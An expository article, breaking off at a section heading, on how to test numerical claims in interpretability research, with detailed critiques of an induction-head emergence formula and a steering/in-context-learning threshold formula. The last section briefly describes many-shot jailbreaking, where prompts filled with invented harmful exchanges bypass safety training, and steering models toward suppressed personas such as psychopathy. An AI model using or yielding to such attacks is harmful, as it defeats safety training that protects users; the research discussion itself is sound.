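# Testing quantitative claims in interpretability research

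## What makes a numerical claim about a model testable

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside trained neural networks, the systems behind most current artificial intelligence. Engineers design the training process, but they do not design the computation a network learns and almost never understand it. Interpretability researchers try to work out that computation by measuring and altering the network's internals. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) defines understanding a network as being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour or to reach some other practical goal, such as controlling it.

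Many interpretability findings are verbal, for example that one component detects repeated names. Others are numerical, such as the claim that a behaviour appears at a given point in training, grows with a given dose of an intervention, or depends on a given set of components for 85% of its size. A number is easier to check than a description because a measurement can differ from it by a definite amount. But a match shows very little if the researcher adjusted a formula until it fit existing results. The claim's credibility depends on what the researcher adjusted, which data were new, and how many attempts came before the published one.

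### A language model and the tools for looking inside it

A language model is a neural network that learns from a large body of text to predict the next word. Given the unfinished sentence "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", a competent model assigns a high probability to "Mary" and a low one to "John". To produce these probabilities, the network computes long lists of numbers, called activations, at each layer.

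A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains to read some property from the activations, for instance which of the two names occurs twice. A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the network uses it. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) cite experiments in their preprint *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* in which models encoded linguistic properties that their training task did not need. Steering goes further than probing, because the researcher adds a chosen direction, multiplied by some strength, to the activations and records how the output changes. With the right direction, the model might begin to output "John". Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* that the effect can differ widely from one input to the next.

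A circuit is a subset of a network's components that, according to the researcher, carries out a particular computation. In 2023, Wang and colleagues published a prominent one for sentences of this kind. It consists of attention heads in GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model. Attention heads are the parts of the network that move information from one position in the text to another.

A seed is the number that fixes the random choices in a training run, such as the network's starting values, so runs with different seeds are independent repeats. A checkpoint is a copy of the model saved during a run, and a series of checkpoints shows when an ability appeared in that run. Testing one model on a thousand sentences measures that model's behaviour precisely but doesn't show how a model trained with a second seed would behave. Whether a finding holds across models or checkpoints may also depend on the level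 of description. Hu and colleagues cite work in which a circuit's algorithm stayed much the same across training and model size while the individual heads implementing it changed.

### Thresholds, curves and shares

A threshold is the value of a controlled quantity at which a behaviour changes from one kind to another. "The model begins to complete the sentence correctly at training step 4,000" is a threshold claim. To test it, a researcher has to define what counts as correct, such as completing more than half of the test sentences correctly, or nine in ten. The spacing of the checkpoints also limits the claim's precision. With a checkpoint every 1,000 steps, the claim can only place the change between step 3,000 and step 4,000.

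A curve, or law, is a formula with a few adjustable constants, called parameters, that gives the size of a behaviour for every dataset size or steering strength in a range. Researchers often derive thresholds from such formulas, for example by taking the midpoint of an S-shaped curve, so any fault in the curve carries over to the threshold.

The third kind of claim gives the share of a behaviour that a circuit accounts for. Suppose the full model scores "Mary" 4.0 units higher than "John" on average, and the gap is 3.4 when the researcher disables everything outside the circuit. The share is 3.4 divided by 4.0, or 85%. That figure depends on how the researcher disables the rest of the model. Researchers commonly overwrite the activations with those from another sentence, and Hu and colleagues note that the results of such patching vary with the choice of replacement and the measure of success.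 The account of the cause can also be wrong even when the share is high. *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (2026), a position paper, gives the example of a patching method that moves the behaviour along a direction the network itself may not rely on.

The choice of measure can greatly change a result in all three kinds of claim. *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* (Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2023) describes an earlier study of how widely social media posts spread, where a researcher could honestly publish either of two very different figures from the same data and model specification. Accuracy is close to 100% when the task is to predict whether a post will get at least ten re-posts, because very few posts do. If the model instead has to predict the number of re-posts, it accounts for about 35% of the variation.

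### Five grades of test

The philosopher Deborah Mayo calls a test severe to the extent that a hypothesis, if false, would be unlikely to pass it. *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience* (2024) applies the same standard to interpretability methods, judging them by how likely they are to reveal that a supposed mechanism is absent when it is. Tests of numerical claims fall into five rough grades of severity, and a small example with invented figures shows how they differ.

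A researcher steers the model at strengths 1 to 5 and records the percentage of sentences that it completes with "John". The results lie near a straight line, with some noise. She fits a straight line, which has two parameters, and a quartic (a polynomial with terms up to the fourth power of the strength), which has five.

| Steering strength | Measured (%) | Straight line (%) | Quartic (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
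| 1 | 12 | 11.0 | 12 |
| 2 | 19 | 20.7 | 19 |
| 3 | 32 | 30.4 | 32 |
| 4 | 38 | 40.1 | 38 |
| 5 | 51 | 49.8 | 51 |
| 6 (not used in the fit) | 61 | 59.5 | 112 |

Fit to the data in hand is the weakest grade. Here the quartic fits better than the line, since it passes through all five points and the line misses each by a point or two. But a quartic can be fitted to pass through any five points. Douglas and Magnus (2013), in *State of the field*, remark that one can almost always write a polynomial that runs exactly through every data point, and that nobody should, because the data contain error. A formula that follows the error as well as the pattern overfits. Verbal explanations have a similar weakness. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, cite two published accounts of how a network solves one algorithmic task, which are inconsistent with each other although both are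 apparently valid for the same model. A formula or explanation is a post hoc fit if someone chose its form or parameters after seeing the data. It may well be true, but its agreement with those data is weak evidence for it.

Cross-validation is a stricter test. The researcher leaves out one point, fits the formula to the other four, checks it against the missing point, and repeats this for each point in turn. The straight line now misses by 2 to 3 percentage points, while a polynomial flexible enough to pass through all four remaining points misses by 4.5 to 27. Five measurements are therefore enough to show that the flexible curve overfits, without any new experiment. However, every left-out point comes from the same model, the same sentences and nearly the same range of strengths, and Hofman and colleagues stress that cross-validation estimates performance only on data of the kind already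 collected. The test is also weaker if the researcher picked the formula after looking at all five points, because the left-out point has then already influenced that choice.

Extrapolation tests a formula outside the range of the data used to fit it. At strength 6, the line predicts 59.5%, close to the measured 61%, while the quartic predicts an impossible 112%. The line also gives an impossible value, 108%, at strength 11. We know this from what the percentage measures, not from the five data points. *Model Selection*, a book chapter, argues that such reliance on background knowledge is general, and that a preference for simple formulas is a substitute for background facts about the case. A good extrapolation therefore supports a formula for some distance beyond the data, but how far is a separate judgement.

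The fourth grade is a prediction about a new kind of measurement, with no parameter left to adjust. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) retells an example from optics that the philosopher John Worrall often uses. Sodium light shone through two slits produces a pattern of light and dark fringes. A physicist can use the wave theory of light to calculate the wavelength from these fringes, but they are then poor evidence that light is a wave, because her calculation assumed it. If she uses the same wavelength to calculate the pattern for a single slit, and that pattern appears, the wave theory gains support. In the steering example, the researcher might suppose that the added direction and ordinary context act on the same internal quantity. She would estimate one constant from the steering results and use it, unchanged, to calculate how often the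 model outputs "John" without steering when the sentence contains an extra clause about John.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi have formal terms for the difference between these cases. An explanation's accuracy is the probability it assigns to the data available when it was devised, and its fruitfulness is the probability it assigns to data that were not yet accessible. They compare these to a machine-learning model's scores on its training and test sets. They also ask for precision, meaning that an explanation should assign most of its probability to a narrow range of outcomes. The prediction "between 58% and 62% at strength 6" could easily have failed, so its success teaches more than the success of "steering will raise the percentage", which was almost certain.

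The strongest version of a prediction is a registered one, for which the researcher records the number, the date and the rule for judging it before anyone collects or reads the data. The preprint *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026), for instance, labels every analysis "post hoc" if its authors formulated the tested statement after seeing the result. Registration does not make a prediction more precise, so a vague registered prediction is still a weak test. A researcher can also register an extrapolation as readily as a prediction about a new kind of measurement. Philosophers were debating whether the date of a prediction adds anything to the evidence long before neural networks existed.

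### Prediction versus accommodation

*An Epistemic Advantage of Accommodation over Prediction* (Dellsén, 2025) says that a hypothesis accommodates data if its author designed it to fit them, and predicts data if it fits them without being designed to. By this definition, a hypothesis can predict data that were already known. Astronomers knew about the anomaly in Mercury's orbit long before Einstein's general theory of relativity, yet on the usual account the theory predicted it, because Einstein did not use the anomaly to build the theory.

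In the nineteenth century, William Whewell held that a theory which correctly predicts a surprising result cannot have done so by chance. John Stuart Mill replied that such successes impress the ignorant but should not impress scientists. John Maynard Keynes later called the special virtue of prediction "altogether imaginary". He argued that people who propose a hypothesis before seeing the data usually have some other reason for it, and that this reason, rather than the timing, supports the hypothesis.

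Accommodated data can support a hypothesis, although some philosophers went to the opposite extreme and denied that they ever do. Ronald Giere argued that facts built into a hypothesis never had a chance of refuting it. Two simple examples count against his view. In Mayo's, a teacher adds up her students' test scores, divides by the number of students and announces the class average. She built the hypothesis entirely from the data, and they support it about as well as data can. In *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*, Hitchcock and Sober (2004) describe Marsha, who lays a tape measure along her desk, reads off 150 centimetres and concludes that the desk is between 149 and 151 centimetres wide. The measurement supports her conclusion even though she didn't predict the width beforehand.

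Hitchcock and Sober argue that building a hypothesis from data is a problem only when it leads to overfitting. They imagine two scientists who end up with the same data. Penny Predictor forms her theory from the first part and then accurately predicts the rest, while Annie Accommodator sees all the data before proposing hers. An onlooker who knows only this should expect Penny's theory to predict future data better, because Annie may have fitted her theory to noise. Penny could have done so too, but then her predictions for the second part would probably have failed.

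The onlooker's ignorance matters to the argument, because flexibility is something one can often measure directly. Hitchcock and Sober use the Akaike Information Criterion, a score that estimates how well a family of formulas will predict new data:

score = log Pr(data | best-fitting formula) − k

Here k is the number of adjustable parameters, and a higher score is better. Suppose the measurement errors in the five steering results are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. Leaving out a constant that both formulas share, the line loses 1.5 for its imperfect fit and 2 for its parameters, for a score of −3.5. The quartic loses nothing for fit and 5 for its parameters, for a score of −5. The line scores higher, and the calculation uses no dates. Ayonrinde and Jaburi use an expression of the same form, log-accuracy minus complexity, to define a hard-to-vary explanation,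 which is one that can't be freely adjusted to fit conflicting data.

The timing of a prediction therefore doesn't matter for its own sake. If Penny and Annie propose the same theory, or if an onlooker can compute and compare their theories' scores, how each theory was built carries no further weight. Hitchcock and Sober accept this, and Douglas and Magnus read them as saying that prediction has no further value once the criterion is satisfied. A thought experiment by Patrick Maher supports the same conclusion. One person watches 99 coin tosses, recites the results and predicts that the hundredth will be heads. Another predicts all 99 correctly in advance and also predicts heads for the hundredth. Most people would trust only the second, who seems to have a method that works. But in Marc Lange's version, the 99 results alternate strictly between tails and heads, and the difference in how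 much we trust the two people nearly disappears, because everyone can see the pattern without needing the successful predictions as evidence of it.

The reply is sound when its condition holds, but that condition is hard to meet. Even the number of parameters can mislead. *What is overfitting* (2021) discusses "benign" overfitting, in which a model fits noisy training data exactly and still does well on new cases. Also, k counts only the parameters in the reported formula and leaves out the formulas that the researcher tried and dropped.

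### When readers cannot see how many versions came before

Mayo gives the cautionary example of a study that compared many infant experiences, such as weaning and toilet training, with later traits such as nail biting and adjustment to school. The study found several strong correlations. With so many pairs, some were likely to occur by chance, and an investigator could pick those out afterwards and present each as a discovery.

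An interpretability researcher can choose the layer to steer, the direction, the sentences, the measure of success, the definition of "changed" and the formula. Three layers, four measures and two formulas make 24 versions of one experiment. Suppose the claimed effect does not exist and each version has a 5% chance of looking successful by luck. If the versions were independent, the chance that at least one succeeds would be 1 − 0.95²⁴, or about 71%. Versions that share data are not independent, so the true figure is usually lower, but it is still well above 5%. A reader who sees only the successful version can't tell whether the chance of a lucky success was 5% or much higher. The formula in the paper may have only two parameters and an excellent Akaike score, but that score doesn't account for the number of versions tried.

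Separating training data from test data does not fully solve this problem. Hofman and colleagues point out that a researcher who tries many framings of a problem during training and validation can choose the one that happens to look best, which makes the result too optimistic even if she uses the test set only once. If she adjusts the model after a disappointing test score, the next test score no longer estimates performance on unseen data.

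Recording a predicted number before the measurement prevents researchers from choosing the version of a claim that fits the result. The timing therefore matters as information for the reader. Douglas and Magnus describe a scientist who secretly gathers evidence, adjusts her theory to it, and then publicly "predicts" what she already knows. Her theory has the same logical relation to the evidence as it would after an honest prediction, but she has given readers a false reason to believe that she made one attempt and that it could have failed. Douglas and Magnus concede that prediction would be less valuable if everyone had complete information about theories and evidence, but they answer that working scientists never do. Registration is only as reliable as the reporting, because someone who registers twenty predictions can still select by result and publish only the one that came true.

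Dellsén, however, argues that a scientist who has publicly committed to a prediction has a motive to tamper with the data that test it. A scientist who fits a hypothesis to existing data has much less motive, because she can change the hypothesis instead. Data that a hypothesis was fitted to are therefore somewhat less likely to be fraudulent, other things being equal. This worry is much weaker when the model, its checkpoints and the code are public, because others can repeat the measurement.

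A researcher who did not register her formula before seeing the data can partly make up for this by publishing all 24 versions she tried, including the failures. Readers can then judge how flexible her search was. The more complete the record is, the less it matters whether the formula or the data came first.

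## A formula for when induction heads appear

An induction head is an attention head that continues a pattern from earlier in the same text. If a story has mentioned "Mrs Quimby" and later reaches "Mrs" again, an induction head raises the probability of "Quimby", even if the name never occurred in the training data. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) traces the mechanism to two attention heads in different layers. The first copies information about each token (a word or part of a word) into the token after it. The second, the induction head, uses this information to find the token that followed the earlier "Mrs" and raises that token's probability.

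Olsson and colleagues (2022) analysed 34 models over the course of training. They found that induction heads form abruptly and early in models of every size with more than one layer. As the heads form, the models become much better at using earlier text to predict later text. Estimates of when the heads form vary widely. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, cite a range of 1 to 3 billion training tokens from the 2022 work and 64 million to 2 billion from a later study. They offer a formula for calculating this point from two training settings.

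### From attention scores to a formula

To find when induction heads appear, a researcher has to measure how strongly a head behaves like one. The prefix-matching score uses a sequence of 50 random tokens followed by the same 50. At the 51st token, which repeats the first, an induction head should attend to the second token, because that token followed the first one. The score is the share of attention that the head gives to the correct earlier token, averaged over the second half of the sequence. A perfect induction head scores 1, and a head that spreads its attention evenly scores about 0.01. Because the tokens are random, a head can't raise its score by relying on familiar phrases.

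Aoyama and colleagues track the best score of any head in the model through each training run and fit three connected straight lines to it, one each for the flat start, the steep rise and the plateau. They define the emergence point as where the first two lines meet, so it marks the start of the rise, when the head is still weak.

The two settings are the batch size, which is the number of text sequences the model processes before each update of its weights, and the context size, which is the number of tokens in a sequence. Most of the runs trained a two-layer model with 50 million parameters on a billion tokens of English web text. A full grid of settings would have cost too much, so the researchers varied one setting at a time. They tried batch sizes from 4 to 512 with the context fixed at 1,024, and contexts from 4 to 2,048 with the batch fixed at 16. They also trained models of 125 and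 350 million parameters, with seven configurations each, and added six models from Pythia, a public family with many early checkpoints. An ordinary least-squares regression on the logarithms then gave

U = e^13.26 / (B^0.37 × C^0.62)

where U is the number of updates before emergence, B the batch size and C the context size.

For a batch size of 16 and a context length of 1,024, the numerator is about 574,000. The denominator is 16^0.37 × 1,024^0.62, or about 2.8 × 73.5 = 205, so the formula gives about 2,800 updates. Each update covers 16 × 1,024 = 16,384 tokens, so induction heads should appear after about 46 million tokens. Doubling the batch size reduces the number of updates by 23% but doubles the tokens in each, so the total number of tokens rises by 55%. Differences in batch size may therefore explain much of the disagreement between earlier estimates in tokens.

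The answer also depends on how researchers define emergence. Aoyama and colleagues repeated the regression with other measures, including the share of repeated tokens that the model predicts correctly. With the constants fitted to that measure, the same configuration needs about 9,200 updates, or 150 million tokens. A head can begin attending to the right place well before the correct token becomes the model's top choice.

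### Which data were new

Aoyama and colleagues call their equation a predictive law, and an engineer can calculate U before training begins. Their main evidence is a correlation of 0.986 between the token counts calculated from the formula and the observed ones. But according to the appendix, they estimated the formula's three constants from all 35 models in the comparison, including the six Pythia models. The correlation therefore measures how well the formula fits the data used to estimate its constants, which is the weakest grade of test. They also excluded three runs, with context lengths of 4, 8 and 16, because no induction heads formed. For a batch size of 16 and a context length of 16, the formula gives an emergence point of about 9 million tokens, but the model trained with those settings had no induction heads after a billion.

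The appendix also reports a stricter test, a five-fold cross-validation with seven models left out in each fold. The researchers scored each fold with R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than the average of the test data. The five scores range from 0.77 to 0.93, which is good evidence that the formula captures a real trend within the tested settings. The scores are probably a little too high, because all six Pythia models have the same batch and context size. Unless all six fell into one fold, the regression was tested on some models with exactly the same settings as models it was fitted to.

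The Pythia models are mainly a test of whether model size matters. They range from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, all with a batch of 1,024 and a context of 2,048, so the formula gives the same emergence point for all of them, about 390 updates or 820 million tokens. When the researchers added model size to the regression, its exponent was −0.003, with a 95% interval from −0.13 to 0.125. They conclude that emergence does not depend on size. But a model with 7 billion parameters is 140 times as large as one with 50 million, and 140^0.125 is about 1.9, so the data are also compatible with the largest models needing nearly twice as many updates as the smallest, or only about half as many.

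The tested ranges are narrower than the paper claims. It reports more than three orders of magnitude in model size, but 50 million to 7 billion parameters is a little over two orders of magnitude. It reports five orders of magnitude in tokens per update, but 500 to 2 million is about three and a half. Only the Pythia models lie above roughly 524,000 tokens per update, so the upper end of that range was tested with only one combination of settings.

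The researchers also trained six of their configurations with two additional seeds. They refitted the law's three constants to the six points from each seed, so the new runs do not test the published constants. The average batch exponent changed from −0.37 to −0.47. For a batch of 4 and a context of 1,024, the original constants give 4,700 updates and the new averages give 6,700.

Readers can still make the missing comparison, because the paper gives each configuration's average emergence point over the three seeds. These averages are given as logarithms, and they are consistent with the rest of the paper if the base is 10. The averages, converted to updates and tokens, compare with the published formula as follows.

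| Batch size | Context size | Updates, formula | Updates, measured | Tokens, formula | Tokens, measured |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 16 | 64 | 15,600 | 20,300 | 16 million | 21 million |
| 16 | 256 | 6,600 | 6,700 | 27 million | 28 million |
| 16 | 1,024 | 2,800 | 3,200 | 46 million | 53 million |
| 16 | 2,048 | 1,800 | 2,900 | 60 million | 94 million |
| 128 | 1,024 | 1,300 | 970 | 170 million | 127 million |
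| 512 | 1,024 | 780 | 810 | 407 million | 426 million |

Three of the formula's six values are within about 15% of the measured ones. The worst is too low by a factor of 1.6, even though the formula's constants were fitted to these same configurations. Variation between seeds alone doesn't explain that error, since the three runs at a context of 2,048 differed by only about 2%, though three seeds give at best a rough idea of the spread.

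### What a correlation of 0.986 leaves out

A correlation coefficient measures how closely points follow some straight line, which need not be the line where prediction equals observation. If every prediction on a logarithmic plot were ten times too high, the correlation would not change. Logarithmic axes also make large errors look small. The formula's values for the 35 models range from 12 million to 820 million tokens, and on an axis covering that range, an error by a factor of 1.6 moves a point only a short distance.

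Measuring in tokens raises the correlation further. The number of tokens is the number of updates multiplied by the batch size and the context size. The batch size and context size are known exactly, and their product varies about 4,000-fold across the models. This product is a factor in both the predicted and the observed token counts, so they would rise together even if the formula for U were poor.

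The six configurations in the table show how strong this effect is. A rule that ignores the settings and always predicts that induction heads appear after 3,160 updates, the geometric mean of the six measured values, is wrong by a factor of 6.4 for the first configuration and 3.9 for the last. Converted to tokens and put on logarithmic axes, its predictions still correlate with the measurements at 0.98, the same as the published formula's on these six points. The formula is better than the constant rule, but the difference shows up in the size of the errors and in the cross-validation, which used updates. Anyone planning a training run needs to know the typical error, for instance that half the predictions are within 15% and the worst is off by 60%.

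### How checkpoints limit the measurement

Aoyama and colleagues saved a checkpoint every million tokens up to 10 million, every 10 million up to 100 million, and every 100 million after that. The fitted lines can meet anywhere between two checkpoints, so the emergence point looks more precise than the data allow. Its exact position also depends on assuming that the score rises in a straight line.

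For a batch of 128 and a context of 1,024, the formula gives 170 million tokens and the measured value is 127 million. This apparent error of a third may come from the fitted lines, because no checkpoint lies between 100 and 200 million. Additional seeds cannot show whether it does if every run has the same gap. The error for a batch of 16 and a context of 2,048 is more certain, because there are checkpoints at 70, 80 and 90 million between the formula's 60 million and the measured 94 million.

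Coarser checkpoints can shift the measured date when induction heads appear by billions of tokens. In the preprint *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (2026), Xu counted the heads in three public models, each with about a billion active parameters, whose attention to the correct token was at least 50 times a baseline. Pythia 1B had three such heads by about 6 billion tokens, OLMoE 1B-7B by 20 billion and OLMo 1B by 23 billion. The formula's prediction of 820 million tokens for Pythia might therefore seem too early by a factor of about seven.

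Xu records when several heads have become strong and the circuit has reached roughly its final size, while Aoyama and colleagues record when the best head begins to improve. In Pythia 1B, the head that ended up strongest was at 0.2 times the baseline after 0.54 billion tokens, 3.9 times after 1.07 billion and 172 times after 6.3 billion. These are successive checkpoints in the main series, so the head could have crossed the 50-fold line anywhere between the last two. A separate check of the method found a head already at 125 times the baseline at 2.1 billion tokens. An onset near 820 million tokens fits these numbers, but this agreement is not independent support for the formula, because Pythia 1B was one of the 35 models in the regression.

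OLMo and OLMoE were not in the regression, so they could have tested the formula, but their earliest public checkpoints, at 2 billion and 20 billion tokens respectively, are too late. Both models processed between 2 and 4 million tokens per update, and for typical combinations of batch and context size, the formula predicts that induction heads appear at around a billion tokens. OLMoE already had strong induction heads at its first checkpoint, so 20 billion tokens is only an upper limit on when they appeared. Each of the three models also comes from a single training run.

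### Where the power law may fail

The formula is a power law, so each doubling of the context should reduce the number of updates by 35%. Its exponent is 0.62, but the measurements with a batch of 16 give an exponent of about 0.80 between contexts of 64 and 256, 0.53 between 256 and 1,024, and only 0.16 between 1,024 and 2,048. The benefit of a longer context seems to run out, and the formula averages over this change.

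A theoretical result points the same way. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) studied a simplified two-layer model that has to find the label of one item in a list of item-label pairs. They proved that, under their assumptions, the time until an induction head emerges grows with the square of the number of pairs, so doubling the list quadruples that time. In the fitted formula, however, a longer context makes induction heads emerge sooner.

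The two results can both be right, because the simplified task isolates one effect of context length. A longer list contains more wrong answers, which weakens the signal for finding the correct one. In ordinary text, a longer context also adds tokens to each update and contains more repeated pairs of tokens. Aoyama and colleagues suggest that these benefits level off at large contexts while the search keeps getting harder. They stress that this explanation is tentative, and that their formula may hold only before the benefits level off. When they trained models with a batch of 128 and contexts up to 4,096, they saw signs that emergence came later again at the largest contexts. If they are right, the exponent of 0.62 is the net effect of opposing influences over a particular range, so extrapolating to longer contexts is risky.

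The formula also has no term for the content of the training data. Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, retrained small Pythia models with the original settings, data order and seeds, changing at most 10% of the training samples. They chose the samples that they estimated contributed most to induction heads. Many of these samples were repetitive, such as XML and LaTeX code. Removing them delayed or suppressed the heads, and duplicating them made the heads form sooner, while changing the same number of random samples had no such effect. Batch size and context size were the same in every run, so the formula would give the same formation time for all of them.

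Aoyama and colleagues varied how often token pairs repeat in their web text. This clearly affected how steeply the score rises but had no significant effect on when the rise begins, so part of what Chen and colleagues call a delay may be a slower rise. Larger differences between datasets remain untested. With the GPT-2 tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens) and a context of 1,024 tokens, when a token recurs in the web text, the same token follows it as before about 14% of the time. In the Pile, the dataset used to train the Pythia models, this happens 54% of the time. The Pythia models therefore differ from the other 29 in both data and batch size, and the regression can't separate the effects of the two.

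### What a real forecast would look like

The formula is precise enough to forecast new runs, provided someone first fixes the constants and the rule for judging them. A useful experiment would compare two configurations with the same number of tokens per update. For example, a batch of 512 with a context of 128 and a batch of 16 with a context of 4,096 both use 65,536 tokens per update. The formula gives about 2,800 updates for the first and 1,200 for the second. If only the number of tokens per update mattered, both runs would need the same number of updates, about 1,700 by interpolation between the measurements in the table.

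The researcher would publish these numbers before training, with a margin such as 25% either way. She would train several seeds of each configuration and save a checkpoint every 50 updates or so. The original study's schedule would give no checkpoints between 100 and 200 million tokens, and the formula predicts emergence at 185 million for the first configuration. She would also keep the original model, dataset, tokenizer and learning rate, so that a miss would be evidence against the two exponents and not the effect of some other change. The forecast for the long context looks more likely to fail. If the number of updates kept falling only as slowly as it did between contexts of 1,024 and 2,048, induction heads would appear after about 2,600 updates, more than twice the formula's figure.

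## A cross-validated threshold for in-context examples and steering

A language model can pick up a behaviour from examples in its prompt without any change to its weights, which researchers call in-context learning. In many-shot jailbreaking, an attacker uses this to bypass safety training by filling the prompt with dozens of invented exchanges in which an assistant gives harmful answers. As examples are added, the model's own answers barely change at first, then change quickly. Steering can produce the same behaviour by changing the model's internal activations. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (posted November 2025, revised March 2026), Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues present a formula for the number of examples at which a model switches, given the strength of the steering. Their headline correlation comes from held-out data, unlike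 the one for the induction-head formula.

### Persona questions and a steering vector

The main experiments use five sets of questions, each about a persona that safety training normally suppresses: psychopathy, Machiavellianism, narcissism, moral nihilism and the belief that life has no meaning. Each set has 1,000 statements, and the model answers Yes or No to whether it would make each one. The persona would answer Yes to half of them and No to the other half, so a model can't imitate it by always agreeing. A prompt with N examples contains N earlier exchanges in which the assistant answered as the persona would, followed by a new question. The researchers read the probability of the persona's answer directly from the model's output.

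To build the steering vector, the researchers ran the model on questions followed by either the persona's answer or the opposite answer. They recorded the activations at the last token in one layer, averaged each group and subtracted one average from the other. The steering magnitude m multiplies this vector, so a negative m pushes the model away from the persona. To choose the layer, they had first tried every second layer at magnitudes of −1, 0 and 1 and kept the one where steering worked best. This was layer 12 in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the model used for the main results.

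### From a belief to a crossover point

Bigelow and colleagues treat the probability p of the persona's answer as the model's degree of belief in the persona. Their formula uses the log odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), which is 0 when p is 50%, positive above that and negative below it. By Bayes' rule, the log odds after seeing evidence equal the log odds before it plus a term for the strength of the evidence.

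The starting value is a constant b. An ideal observer who simply counted matching answers would gain the same amount from every example, so the evidence would grow in proportion to N. Earlier studies of in-context learning had found diminishing returns, with the n-th example contributing an amount proportional to n^(−α). Adding up N such contributions gives roughly γN^(1−α), where γ is another constant. For steering, the researchers assume that the persona corresponds to a direction in the activations from which a simple classifier could read the belief. Moving a distance m along that direction then changes the log odds by a·m. Together these give

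log odds = a·m + b + γN^(1−α)

Only part of this equation comes from Bayes' rule, since the exponent comes from earlier measurements. Any theory in which the effects of examples and steering add on the log-odds scale would lead to the same equation, whether or not it involves beliefs. A good fit is therefore better evidence that the two effects add than that steering changes a prior belief.

The crossover point N* is the number of examples at which both answers are equally likely. Setting the log odds to zero gives γN^(1−α) = −(a·m + b), and therefore

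N*(m) = [−(a·m + b)/γ]^(1/(1−α))

This holds when a·m + b is negative. Otherwise the model needs no examples, because it already gives the persona's answer at least half the time.

Suppose a, b, γ and α have the invented values 1, −4, 1 and 0.5. Without steering or examples, the log odds are −4, which is a probability of 1.8%. The evidence grows as the square root of N and has to reach 4, so the threshold is 4² = 16 examples. Steering with m = 1 reduces the required evidence to 3 and the threshold to 9. Increasing α to 0.6 raises the outer exponent from 2 to 2.5 and the unsteered threshold to 4^2.5 = 32.

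### How errors in the constants reach the threshold

The outer exponent magnifies any error in the bracket. If b is really −4.4, a 10% difference, the unsteered threshold rises 21%, from 16 to 19.4. At m = 3, where steering almost cancels the starting value, the same error nearly doubles the threshold, though only from one example to about two.

An error in α affects large thresholds most. The table gives N* for three sets of constants, all with a = 1 and b = −4.

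| Steering magnitude m | α = 0.5, γ = 1 | α = 0.6, γ = 1 | α = 0.6, γ = 1.32 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 9 | 16 | 8 |
| 0 | 16 | 32 | 16 |
| −1 | 25 | 56 | 28 |
| −3 | 49 | 130 | 65 |

A fitting procedure is unlikely to confuse the first two sets of constants, because the second gives a threshold of 32 where the data show 16. The last column shows a more realistic error, in which a larger γ compensates for the larger α. The unsteered threshold is 16 again, and the thresholds at m = 1 and m = −1 differ from those in the first column by only one and three examples. Noisy measurements around these points could hardly separate the two sets. At m = −3, however, the first column gives 49 examples and the last gives 65. Errors that cancel within the measured range can reappear outside it, so a threshold needs its own margin of error, for instance from refitting all four constants together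 on many resampled versions of the data.

### What ten-fold cross-validation tested

Bigelow and colleagues tested 33 steering magnitudes from −10 to 10 and 25 example counts from 0 to 128, with 100 random prompts for each combination. The fits used 29 of the magnitudes, which is consistent with leaving out ±5 and ±10. For each persona, the researchers therefore fitted the four constants to 29 × 25 = 725 average probabilities. In each of the ten rounds they held out three neighbouring magnitudes, except for one round in which they held out two.

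The predictions correlated with the held-out averages at 0.98, averaged over the five personas. For the crossover points, the correlation was 0.97. In Qwen-2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, two other models of similar size, the correlations were 0.98 and 0.97 for the probabilities and 0.91 and 0.97 for the crossover points. The correlation for the probabilities was also 0.98 in the much larger Llama-3.1-70B, which adopted the personas after only a few examples.

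Most of these predictions are interpolations. When magnitudes 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 are missing, the fit still includes 0 and 0.4. With the invented constants above and 16 examples, the formula gives a probability of 55.0% at m = 0.2. A straight line between the probabilities at 0 and 0.4, which requires no theory, gives 54.9%. Success here shows that the behaviour changes smoothly with steering, but it is little evidence for this formula over another smooth one. Of the 29 magnitudes, 21 lie between −1 and 1, where Bigelow and colleagues describe the effect of steering as approximately linear. The rounds at the ends of the range are harder because the formula has to extrapolate. For example, the round that leaves out −3 also leaves out −2.5. An average correlation doesn't show how well the formula did on those rounds.

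Easy cases also raise the correlations for the probabilities. With many examples, the model gives the persona's answer almost every time, so much of the grid is a plateau near 100%. The researchers weighted the data to reduce the plateau's influence on the fit, but a formula that only separated the plateau from the low region would still correlate well with the whole grid. The crossover points are a better test, but as with the induction heads, the correlation doesn't measure the typical error, and the tested numbers of examples are 16 apart above 64.

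No cross-validation round held out all the data for a given number of examples. Every fit included data for 128 examples at other steering magnitudes, so the cross-validation doesn't test predictions for 256 or 1,000 examples. A stricter test with the existing data would fit the constants to prompts with at most 32 examples and predict the rest. It would be most informative for strong negative steering, where the crossover occurs only after many examples.

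The cross-validation also didn't test transfer to a new persona or model, because each combination of persona and model has its own four constants. A researcher could estimate b for a new persona from a single measurement taken without steering or examples. The other three constants require steered prompts and prompts with many examples, which is most of the experiment the formula would ideally replace. The results for Qwen and Gemma therefore show that an equation of the same shape describes several models after someone has measured each one. That shape also fit a task in which the model learns to swap the labels of financial news sentences (0.96), and fit somewhat less well for personas that models adopt more readily, such as an interest in science (0.87).

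### Where steering stops working

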